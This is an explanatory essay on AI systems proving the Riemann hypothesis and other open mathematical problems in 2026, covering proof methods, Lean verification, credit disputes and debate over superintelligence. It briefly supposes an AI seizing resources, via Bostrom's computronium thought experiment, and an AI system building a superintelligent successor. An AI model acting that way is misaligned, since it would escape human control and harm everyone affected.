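In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that no zero has a real part of exactly 1. For the next 130 years nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line, however thin. OpenAI did so on 30 September 2026, when it released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed up on the result within weeks. Lowering the bound from 7/8 to 1/2, which would prove the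 Riemann hypothesis, still looked like a different problem.

### How it became a test for AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to get as much computing power as possible. Williams (2026) retells this thought experiment in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Bostrom was writing about goals and wanted a request that sounds harmless. A hard theorem works well because more computing power always seems to help. The AI in the story must already be a superintelligence, since it can rebuild planets, so the story gives no reason to think that only a superintelligence could find a proof.

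In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a better reason for choosing the hypothesis as a test. He said that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A proof would then be evidence that an AI can come up with new ideas as well as carry out long calculations.

After the proof appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his post. Miners took canaries underground because toxic gas makes the birds collapse before it is strong enough to kill a person. On this analogy, a proof is a warning that dangerous AI is close, which is a weaker claim than saying that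 superintelligence is here.

Musk made the stronger claim. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports him saying that a proof would show that AI had done something beyond current human ability and would meet his definition of superintelligence. The article, published on 7 December, describes the hypothesis as unresolved, which was more than two weeks out of date. Musk had already posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" on 22 November, in a message that the Dutch site GeenStijl embedded in *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé*. The same day he called the proof another stunning achievement of superintelligence, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克*, 2026). The word "another" fits badly with the criterion, because if superintelligence had earlier achievements, the proof can't be what established that it exists.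 And if Musk first stated the criterion after the proof, he was choosing a feat that AI had already performed, which naming a test problem in advance is supposed to prevent.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote more cautiously that superintelligence "is arriving", and called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He went on to warn of a system a thousand times more capable than humans "in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Proving a theorem in number theory is at most an early sign of such broad ability.

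### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had already tried once to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had improved a partial result. Mathematicians knew that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros have real part 1/2, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent. Scientific American wrote that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the magazine that even on an optimistic view, none of these approaches led to a proof of the hypothesis. Even a lower bound of 100 percent would not have proved it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage.

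The successful attempt started from a different place. Around 1940 André Weil had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems, in which one counts solutions instead of primes. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a much simpler way to prove it. His method relies on a fact about polynomials, expressions such as x³ − 2x + 5. A polynomial of degree 100, meaning that its highest power is x^100, has at most 100 zeros. If each of those zeros counts five times over, which mathematicians call multiplicity 5, there can be at most 20 of them. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero, with high multiplicity, at every solution of the equation he was studying. Then

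number of solutions ≤ degree ÷ multiplicity,

and he kept the degree low enough for this limit to be useful.

To show that a zero of a polynomial has high multiplicity, one checks that the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which for decades was one of the obstacles to using the method on ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with chains of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a function with a great deal of symmetry, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one extra order of multiplicity.

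*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the rest of the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. This part compares a lower and an upper bound on a kind of volume that a family of automorphic forms has. The volume can't be too small, for much the same reason that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than 1 in size. The upper bound falls as the error in the prime count rises, so a large enough error would push it below the lower bound, which is impossible.

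A toy version shows how the length of the chain enters. Let X be the number up to which one counts primes, m the number of lifts and R the error, and suppose that the two bounds together give

m × R ≤ X + m².

Dividing by m gives R ≤ X/m + m. For X = 1,000,000, a chain of either 10 or 100,000 lifts limits the error to 100,010, while a chain of 1,000 lifts limits it to 2,000. The best length is √X, which limits the error to 2√X, the order of magnitude that the hypothesis requires. The real inequality is far more complicated, but the gain also grows in proportion to m and part of the loss in proportion to m².

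Claude proposed √X as the length of the chain. In the four-page note he published with the proof, Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and then asked what else the length could have been. The choice does look natural in hindsight, but it was bold, because a chain that gets longer as X grows needs ever larger groups of symmetries.

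By Alpöge's account, there were tens of such moments. He brought the problem, which he had planned to work on someday since he was a student. He noticed that an argument OpenAI had published was a form of Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for primes. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude handled the automorphic forms on larger groups, a subject Alpöge says he has little mastery of. The timeline in his note, which Claude compiled, covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November.

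This division of credit comes from the human collaborator, who works for the company that sells the AI. But he had no obvious reason to understate his own part in such a famous proof, except perhaps generosity or loyalty to his employer. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio also credited earlier work, nearly all of it by people, when he remarked that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

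### Seventeen million lines of Lean

According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), Alpöge posted only the formal proof, an archive of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines. There was also a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, whose first theorem began by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. He thought this version was unreadable and did not release it.

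Dozens of people rebuilt the archive on their own machines within a day. On 21 November the developers of Lean and of Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, the code must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid.

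The first criterion needs human judgement, which in this case came before the proof. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that specialists had examined for years. That scrutiny was needed because Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so it assigns one to the zeta function even at s = 1, where the true function is infinite. Fukui recounts how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for that reason alone. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1 anyway.

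Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly. For the last criterion, Lean's own kernel and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland at MIT, who edits a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 files himself. For the proof to be wrong, all the checkers would need faults that let through the same false proof.

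J. L. Nielsen nevertheless called the archive invalid because some of the conditions inside it are trivially true. In response, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) rebuilt the archive and traced its dependencies. The complaint rests on a misunderstanding of what a kernel does. A trivial condition in the middle of a proof may be useless, but it can't make a false conclusion follow. It would be a problem only in the final statement, which came from Mathlib.

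On 25 November a team at Anthropic published a rewrite that proves the same theorems in 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code. Independent checks under six kernels finished the next day. The original had 17 million lines, roughly 150 times as many as the rewrite, so most of them were unnecessary and their number is a poor measure of how hard the problem was.

The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, as has its generalised form, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

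Some mathematicians and philosophers still object to calling this a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human understood the document or could answer for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The last point was out of date within a day. The other objections, which concern what mathematics is for, are stronger, although the prose proof that now exists weakens them. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem met the same complaint in 1976, and nobody now doubts that four colours are enough. As evidence of what an AI can do, a correct proof that people struggle to follow counts for at least as much as an easy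 one.

### Whether the proof shows superintelligence

Musk's criterion depends on the proof being beyond current human ability, and the evidence for this is that no human has found one. The same was true of Fermat's last theorem, stated around 1637, until Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. He and Richard Taylor repaired a gap in it before it was published in 1995. If doing what no human has done were enough to be superhuman, Wiles would be superhuman. Restricting the criterion to machines would exclude him, but it would still make EQP, the equation-manipulating program that solved the Robbins problem in 1996, a superintelligence.

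The criterion also requires that humans could not have found a proof. The 167 years of failure by very good mathematicians are weaker evidence for this than they look, because Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Wiles proved it. In the 1980s other mathematicians connected it to a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Wiles then needed less than a decade. The Riemann proof also uses tools that earlier generations didn't have, so Hadamard could not have written it, however clever he was. The OpenAI argument that reminded Alpöge of Stepanov had been public for only a short time, and nobody knows what human number theorists would have done with it in another ten years.

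One mathematician may have been close to a proof without AI. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the proof was "all human, with no AI", and that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. Masullo had started the work as Conrad's student about 12 years earlier. The plan had been to bring him to Stanford for a year to finish the text before making it public.

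Phoenix reported in a second article that Masullo immediately called the draft unfit to circulate and said he knew of many errors (凤凰网, *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？*, 2026). About eight hours after the draft's release, mathematicians who had read it with AI's help reported a probable mistake in a key calculation and an invalid inference. The 940-page draft has only a placeholder where the main theorem and its proof should be. Conrad says heavy revision is under way.

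If Masullo can repair the manuscript, it will refute the claim that the problem was beyond people. The AI's advantage would then be speed, by a factor of about 107 (41 days against 12 years). That would still be extraordinary, but computers have had that kind of advantage over people since the 1940s. If he can't repair it, the manuscript will be one of many failed attempts. For now it shows only that a serious expert thought a human proof was within reach.

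The amount of human help also matters. In August Claude worked with almost no guidance and didn't find a proof. In October and November it worked with Alpöge and found one. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had published new results in between and the second attempt may have used a stronger model or more computing power. A proper test would give the same model the same papers, first with no mathematician and then with an ordinary number theorist in place of Alpöge. Until someone runs that test, the proof should count as joint work. By Alpöge's account, he made a difference, at least in the first weeks, so Claude would fail the "human obsolescence" standard, which requires that people have virtually nothing to add.

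Claude and Alpöge easily met the one-year limit in Genewein and colleagues' comparison with 20,000 experts. It is harder to say whether they outdid the experts, because mathematicians had put less work into the Riemann hypothesis than its long history suggests. Matching the experts' 200,000 years of labour between 1859 and 2026 would have taken about 1,200 mathematicians working on it full time for the whole period. The real number was surely a small fraction of that, since few people devote a career to a problem they expect not to solve. The experts might have succeeded where real mathematicians had not, but they would have lacked everything discovered after 2010, some of which the proof may need.

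Even if the pair did outdo 20,000 experts, they did so at one task, and superintelligence requires outdoing them at virtually all tasks. Claude is certainly less narrow than AlphaFold, since it also writes software and answers legal questions, but the proof doesn't measure how well it does those things.

The less likely a lesser system was to find the proof, the stronger the proof is as evidence of superintelligence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the newest models are superintelligent, and that a superintelligence would have found a proof with 90 percent probability. If she gives a lesser system, with an expert's help, a 1 percent chance of finding one, the proof raises her estimate to about 65 percent. If she gives it a 30 percent chance, her estimate rises only to about 6 percent. The second assumption seems closer to the truth. OpenAI's models had solved another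 Millennium Prize problem in September and released hundreds of further results in October, and the same systems still failed at much ordinary work. By November, a very strong mathematical system of uneven ability was the obvious explanation for a new theorem, even one that forecasters had not expected until around 2035.

### Whether the skill extends to AI research

Most of these objections don't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because he doesn't claim that Claude is a superintelligence. He is concerned about the method that produced it. The techniques that made Claude so good at proofs, he wrote, should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and improving AI is one of those things. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, so nobody can build a bomb from it yet, but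 the same production line may reach that level.

The comparison with uranium enrichment is stronger than it sounds, because most of the work goes into the early stages. A company that has reached 15 percent has already done well over half of what a weapon requires. But the comparison also assumes that training which takes an AI from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis will take it from there to everything else, which nobody has established. A centrifuge that takes uranium from 5 to 15 percent will take it further because the physics stays the same.

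Yudkowsky also answered the suspicion that AI companies only announce the problems that turn out to be easy. A system of moderate ability will solve a few of the hundreds of famous open problems because they happen to suit it, and the public will hear about those. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. This is a good argument against selection after the fact, but it doesn't show that the problem was a good sample of intellectual work in general, since people named it for its fame and difficulty within mathematics.

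Williams, writing in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over much beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. He says we could end up with models that prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. He also takes seriously the possibility that this intelligence would carry over to other domains.

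Yudkowsky's claim and Williams's doubt are both consistent with an AI that is superhuman at every task with a dependable test and mediocre at the rest. Such a system could arise because training requires thousands of quick, reliable assessments. Lean's kernel can provide these for formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for weddings, where a couple's judgement of how theirs went is slow and subjective. The system would not be a superintelligence by the standard definitions, but that would be little reassurance if it had mastered AI research, because it could then help to build a superintelligent successor.

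So a lot depends on how testable AI research is. Parts of it are close to mathematics, because a computer can measure without human judgement whether a program runs faster or whether a small model learns more from the same data. Williams thinks the work on the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve models, and that it could foreshadow faster progress within months.

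In other parts of AI research, tests take longer and their results are more easily misleading. A model can score well on a benchmark because it has learned the benchmark, whereas a false proof fails however convincing it looks. Failed attempts also take less time and computing in mathematics. In August, Claude tried 650 ideas that went nowhere. If testing each one had meant training a new model for a week, testing them one after another would have taken twelve and a half years, and testing them all at once would have required 650 times the hardware.

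## Other open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was one of several hundred open problems that AI solved in 2026. A long list of solved problems can show how often a system succeeds, which a single solution can't. Suppose a company tries a weak system on 4,000 open problems, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each. The company would have a 98 percent chance of at least one solution to announce, and people who heard only about that one might greatly overrate the system. But the system would typically solve about four problems and almost never more than a dozen. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried.

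The table lists the best-known results of the year. The entries up to October mostly follow the history in Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

| Date | Problem and answer | AI system | Human role | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture: false | Unreleased OpenAI model | Gave it a collection of Erdős problems | Nine mathematicians verified the proof |
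| July | Jacobian conjecture: false in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5 | Levent Alpöge worked with it | Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean |
| 1 August | Ten problems in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased | Helped with manuscripts and formal proofs | Lean |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force: a smooth flow can reach infinite speed | About 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the variants, moved agents between problems, passed ideas between groups | Lean |
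| 6 October | 372 problems across mathematics | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problems, usually wrote one prompt for each | Lean for 42 percent |
| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory: exists in four dimensions | OpenAI system | Earlier work on which the proof rests | Computer check and five outside experts |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture: true | System by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model | Built the research system | Lean, then human experts |
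| 20 November | Navier–Stokes equations without a force: same answer | AI models working with two mathematicians | Joint work by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge | Lean, but with a numerical part still unreleased |
| 23 November | VP versus VNP: different | Claude and, separately, an OpenAI system | Claude wrote Anthropic's paper | Lean |
| 24 November | Strongly polynomial linear programming: possible. Polynomial Hirsch conjecture: false | OpenAI system | OpenAI released both as AI solutions | Lean for the Hirsch result |

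In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. This is called the unit distance problem. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős conjectured that the maximum stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01, once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by using algebraic number theory to construct arrangements that exceed the limit for some fixed power above 1. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

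The November results also came from theoretical computer science. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the last two entries in the table the big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming means finding the best solution under simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The constraints enclose a many-sided shape, and the best solution lies at one of its corners. The oldest practical method walks along the edges from corner to corner. The Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short walk always exists. OpenAI disproved this, so a method that only follows edges can't be fast from every starting corner. But OpenAI's other result is an algorithm that is always fast, in the sense that the number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

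VP versus VNP is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that some polynomials that are easy to describe cannot be calculated in a small number of steps. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof of the conjecture. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that, at the time, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statement matches the original conjecture, the one part of the checking that people had previously kept for themselves.

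### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f a force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation says that the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup marks a point where the equations stop describing them.

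With an outside force the problem can look trivial. One can pick any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for f. But the force will usually become infinite too, and it is no surprise that an infinite push produces infinite speed. The official version of the problem therefore requires the force to be smooth. A toy equation for a single speed v shows how a blowup is still possible:

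dv/dt = v² + f

The speed v = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.9, v is 10, and dv/dt and v² are both 100. At t = 0.99, they are both 10,000. The two terms grow without limit but always cancel, so f = dv/dt − v² stays at zero. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. Its acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become huge, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

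The Clay Mathematics Institute offered its prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, one for infinite space and one for space that repeats periodically. The other two say that in these spaces some flow with a smooth force breaks down. OpenAI proved the second pair, which meets the official conditions. The first pair could still be true, because a fluid might always stay smooth without a force even if a carefully chosen force can make it break down. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so without the force it would never have moved. Liu expects the forced version to be much easier than the unforced one and considers it less interesting.

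On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof that an unforced flow can blow up. This result is stronger than OpenAI's because it proves the breakdown statement, since zero counts as a smooth force, and also refutes the smoothness statement, which OpenAI's result does not settle. In the toy equation, the growing terms would have to cancel completely, with no remainder for a force to absorb. The proof's Lean library has about 600,000 lines, compared with 230,000 for OpenAI's. But part of the argument is numerical, and the pair had not released that part when Liu wrote, so outsiders could not yet check the whole proof.

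OpenAI began its September run by giving its newest model all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model that work in parallel and exchange messages, spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found an unforced blowup. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and passed each group's best ideas to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the Lean version.

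The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) while working on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. That is a small fraction of the 200,000 years that Genewein and colleagues give their 20,000 experts, but far more than the competition had.

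OpenAI's agents competed mainly with two people in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out a strategy that most specialists weren't pursuing. They stacked infinitely many harmless flows into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", and the combined flow blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was not smooth. By 2023 the pair had a blowup for the Euler equations with a force of this kind. OpenAI's agents took the remaining step of making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The agents finished first, but they were competing with only a handful of specialists, on the last part of those specialists' own plan.

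### The 372 problems released in October

A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, using far less computing per problem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI put the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical October result.

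People also did less of the work on the October problems; their main contribution was to pose them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. As recently as June, IEEE Spectrum had described Terence Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which humans would keep the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical grunt work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

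OpenAI's model proved that five colours aren't enough to paint the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. It also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model found a way to multiply very large numbers that beats a barrier from the 1960s, though by so little that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use a similar improvement in practice. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was more struck by the solution to a quantum computing problem he had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007, because the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

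Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those it tried. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42 percent. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's team also ran its own checking program on eleven of the preprints and found mistakes in every one, although mistakes in proofs are often repairable. Journal referees also find errors in human papers, but usually before publication.

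According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians generally agree that the collection ranges from work at the level of a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40, to claims that are wrong. The best-known result is the 7/8 bound on the zeros of the zeta function. The Straits Times article *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that this result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". Leech and colleagues count at least three results at that level.

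Specialists who looked up their own fields were also impressed. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments in the first days. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu found almost all the field's major open problems on the list, including one Wu had tried many times with ChatGPT. Henry Wilton counted more than a dozen problems he cares about. He also found the write-ups varied wildly in quality, and expected checking and digesting them to take months.

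Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 attempts partly addresses the second complaint, since it means that about nine in ten produced nothing that OpenAI released. But the total doesn't show how the failures were distributed across fields. The model could, for example, have solved a third of the problems in combinatorics and none in some other field.

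### Whether the results reflect broad skill, selection or easy checking

The collection covers many subjects. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the most prominent problems, which came from number theory, geometry, analysis, algebra, topology, computer science and mathematical physics. Several proofs apply a tool from one field to a distant one. For example, the model used a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a long-standing question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F, and a 2009 theorem about computer circuits in a problem about whole numbers. Roman Sauer, whose comment is also in the Proofs and Prompts collection, recognised a favourite trick of his own in two solutions that he thought "could not be farther apart".

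EQP, the program that solved the Robbins problem in 1996, could not find connections between different fields of mathematics. A mathematician knows only a few fields well, so finding such a connection often depends on the right people meeting. A model trained on the literature of all these fields has an advantage here, which may be one of the main reasons for its success.

However, in all 372 tasks the model had to prove or disprove an exact statement that somebody had already written down. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that make later questions easier to answer. Xie's survey, which relied on AI to read the papers and judge what was new in them, found many new devices inside the proofs but no new theory on the scale of the large frameworks that reorganised parts of twentieth-century mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* adds that every AI result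 it lists began with mathematicians who cared about the question. The October release therefore shows that the model can solve problems in many areas of mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can do the other kinds of work mathematicians do.

The choice of problems could also explain much of AI's apparent success. In the post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky called that suspicion reasonable for the results before the Riemann proof. Success rates depend heavily on who chooses the problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI on ten lemmas, small intermediate results, from their current research. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted six solutions by Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. In a study of 700 open Erdős problems that Liu also dates to February, Aletheia solved four (0.6 percent) without human help.

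Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in a separate ranking. That is 18 percent, about twice the overall rate of 9 percent. I wouldn't rely too heavily on this comparison, because AI produced the ranking and OpenAI may have spent more effort on famous problems. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model solved only easy problems that nobody had bothered with, since one would then expect it to do worse on famous ones.

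Leech and colleagues count only 21 percent of the October results as counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by generating candidates and testing them. The rest are general results, which require an argument.

Another explanation is that these systems are good at whatever a checker can settle. The papers offer a way to test this, since a checker can settle whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clearly written. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and the proof has a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation (assuming that P and NP differ). Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked toward proving the conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson, her husband, that the paper is so badly written that nobody can read it without AI's help. She found many of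 its citations irrelevant or confusing. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read.

People who can prove such theorems can usually explain them to a colleague, so this is a real difference from human mathematicians. It is what one would expect if training rewards valid proofs and little else. A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was in a hurry and didn't ask for good writing. The company has promised better exposition and citations in future releases. If it delivers them without much human editing, that will weaken the case that AI excels only at tasks where results can be clearly checked.

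### Credit and human understanding

OpenAI's system proved that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but it also drew the most formal complaint about credit. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

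Inadequate credit is unfair to the people whose ideas were used, and it makes the AI look more independent than it was, because readers who don't know where an idea came from will attribute it to the system. Xie listed rediscovery without citation as a recurring pattern in the October papers. After OpenAI's ten results in August, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

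OpenAI names no human authors on the October papers. It argues in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. This rule is reasonable for a title page, but it makes careful citations more important, because they are then the only record of what people contributed.

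Many mathematicians have a deeper objection, that a proof nobody understands is a lesser achievement. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group that OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, but OpenAI declined. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

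He replies that understanding can come later, and that mathematicians will then be able to do new things with the ideas. Understanding has already followed in several cases. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the unit distance proof. Tao explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can reverse a set of polynomial formulas. In August Alpöge and two colleagues used Claude to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and another group later analysed its structure. Within weeks of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain on most random inputs, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

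However, these were single results that attracted a lot of attention. If every October problem needed nine mathematicians, the release would occupy more than 3,000 of them. Some of the proofs will probably go unread for years, and AI may have to write the explanations. Moshkovitz complained about the Unique Games paper, but she expects people to have a lot to learn from "the aliens".

The organisers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Their new rules, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each,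 and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory professors for similar changes in hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Until this year, a proof of a hard theorem was good evidence that its author understood the subject.

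## The search for new materials

Discovering new materials is the other standard example of what a superintelligence could do. Google DeepMind announced the discovery of more than two million new crystals as early as November 2023. But "discovering a material" can mean four things: a program predicts that a compound is stable, a laboratory makes it, experts confirm that nobody had made it before, or engineers find a use for it. AI is clearly ahead of people only at predicting stability.

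### Predicting that a crystal is stable

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Chemists judge whether a crystal is likely to exist by its formation energy, the change in energy when the pure elements combine to form it. Programs estimate this energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics, and give the result in electronvolts (eV) per atom. A negative value means the crystal has less energy than the separate elements.

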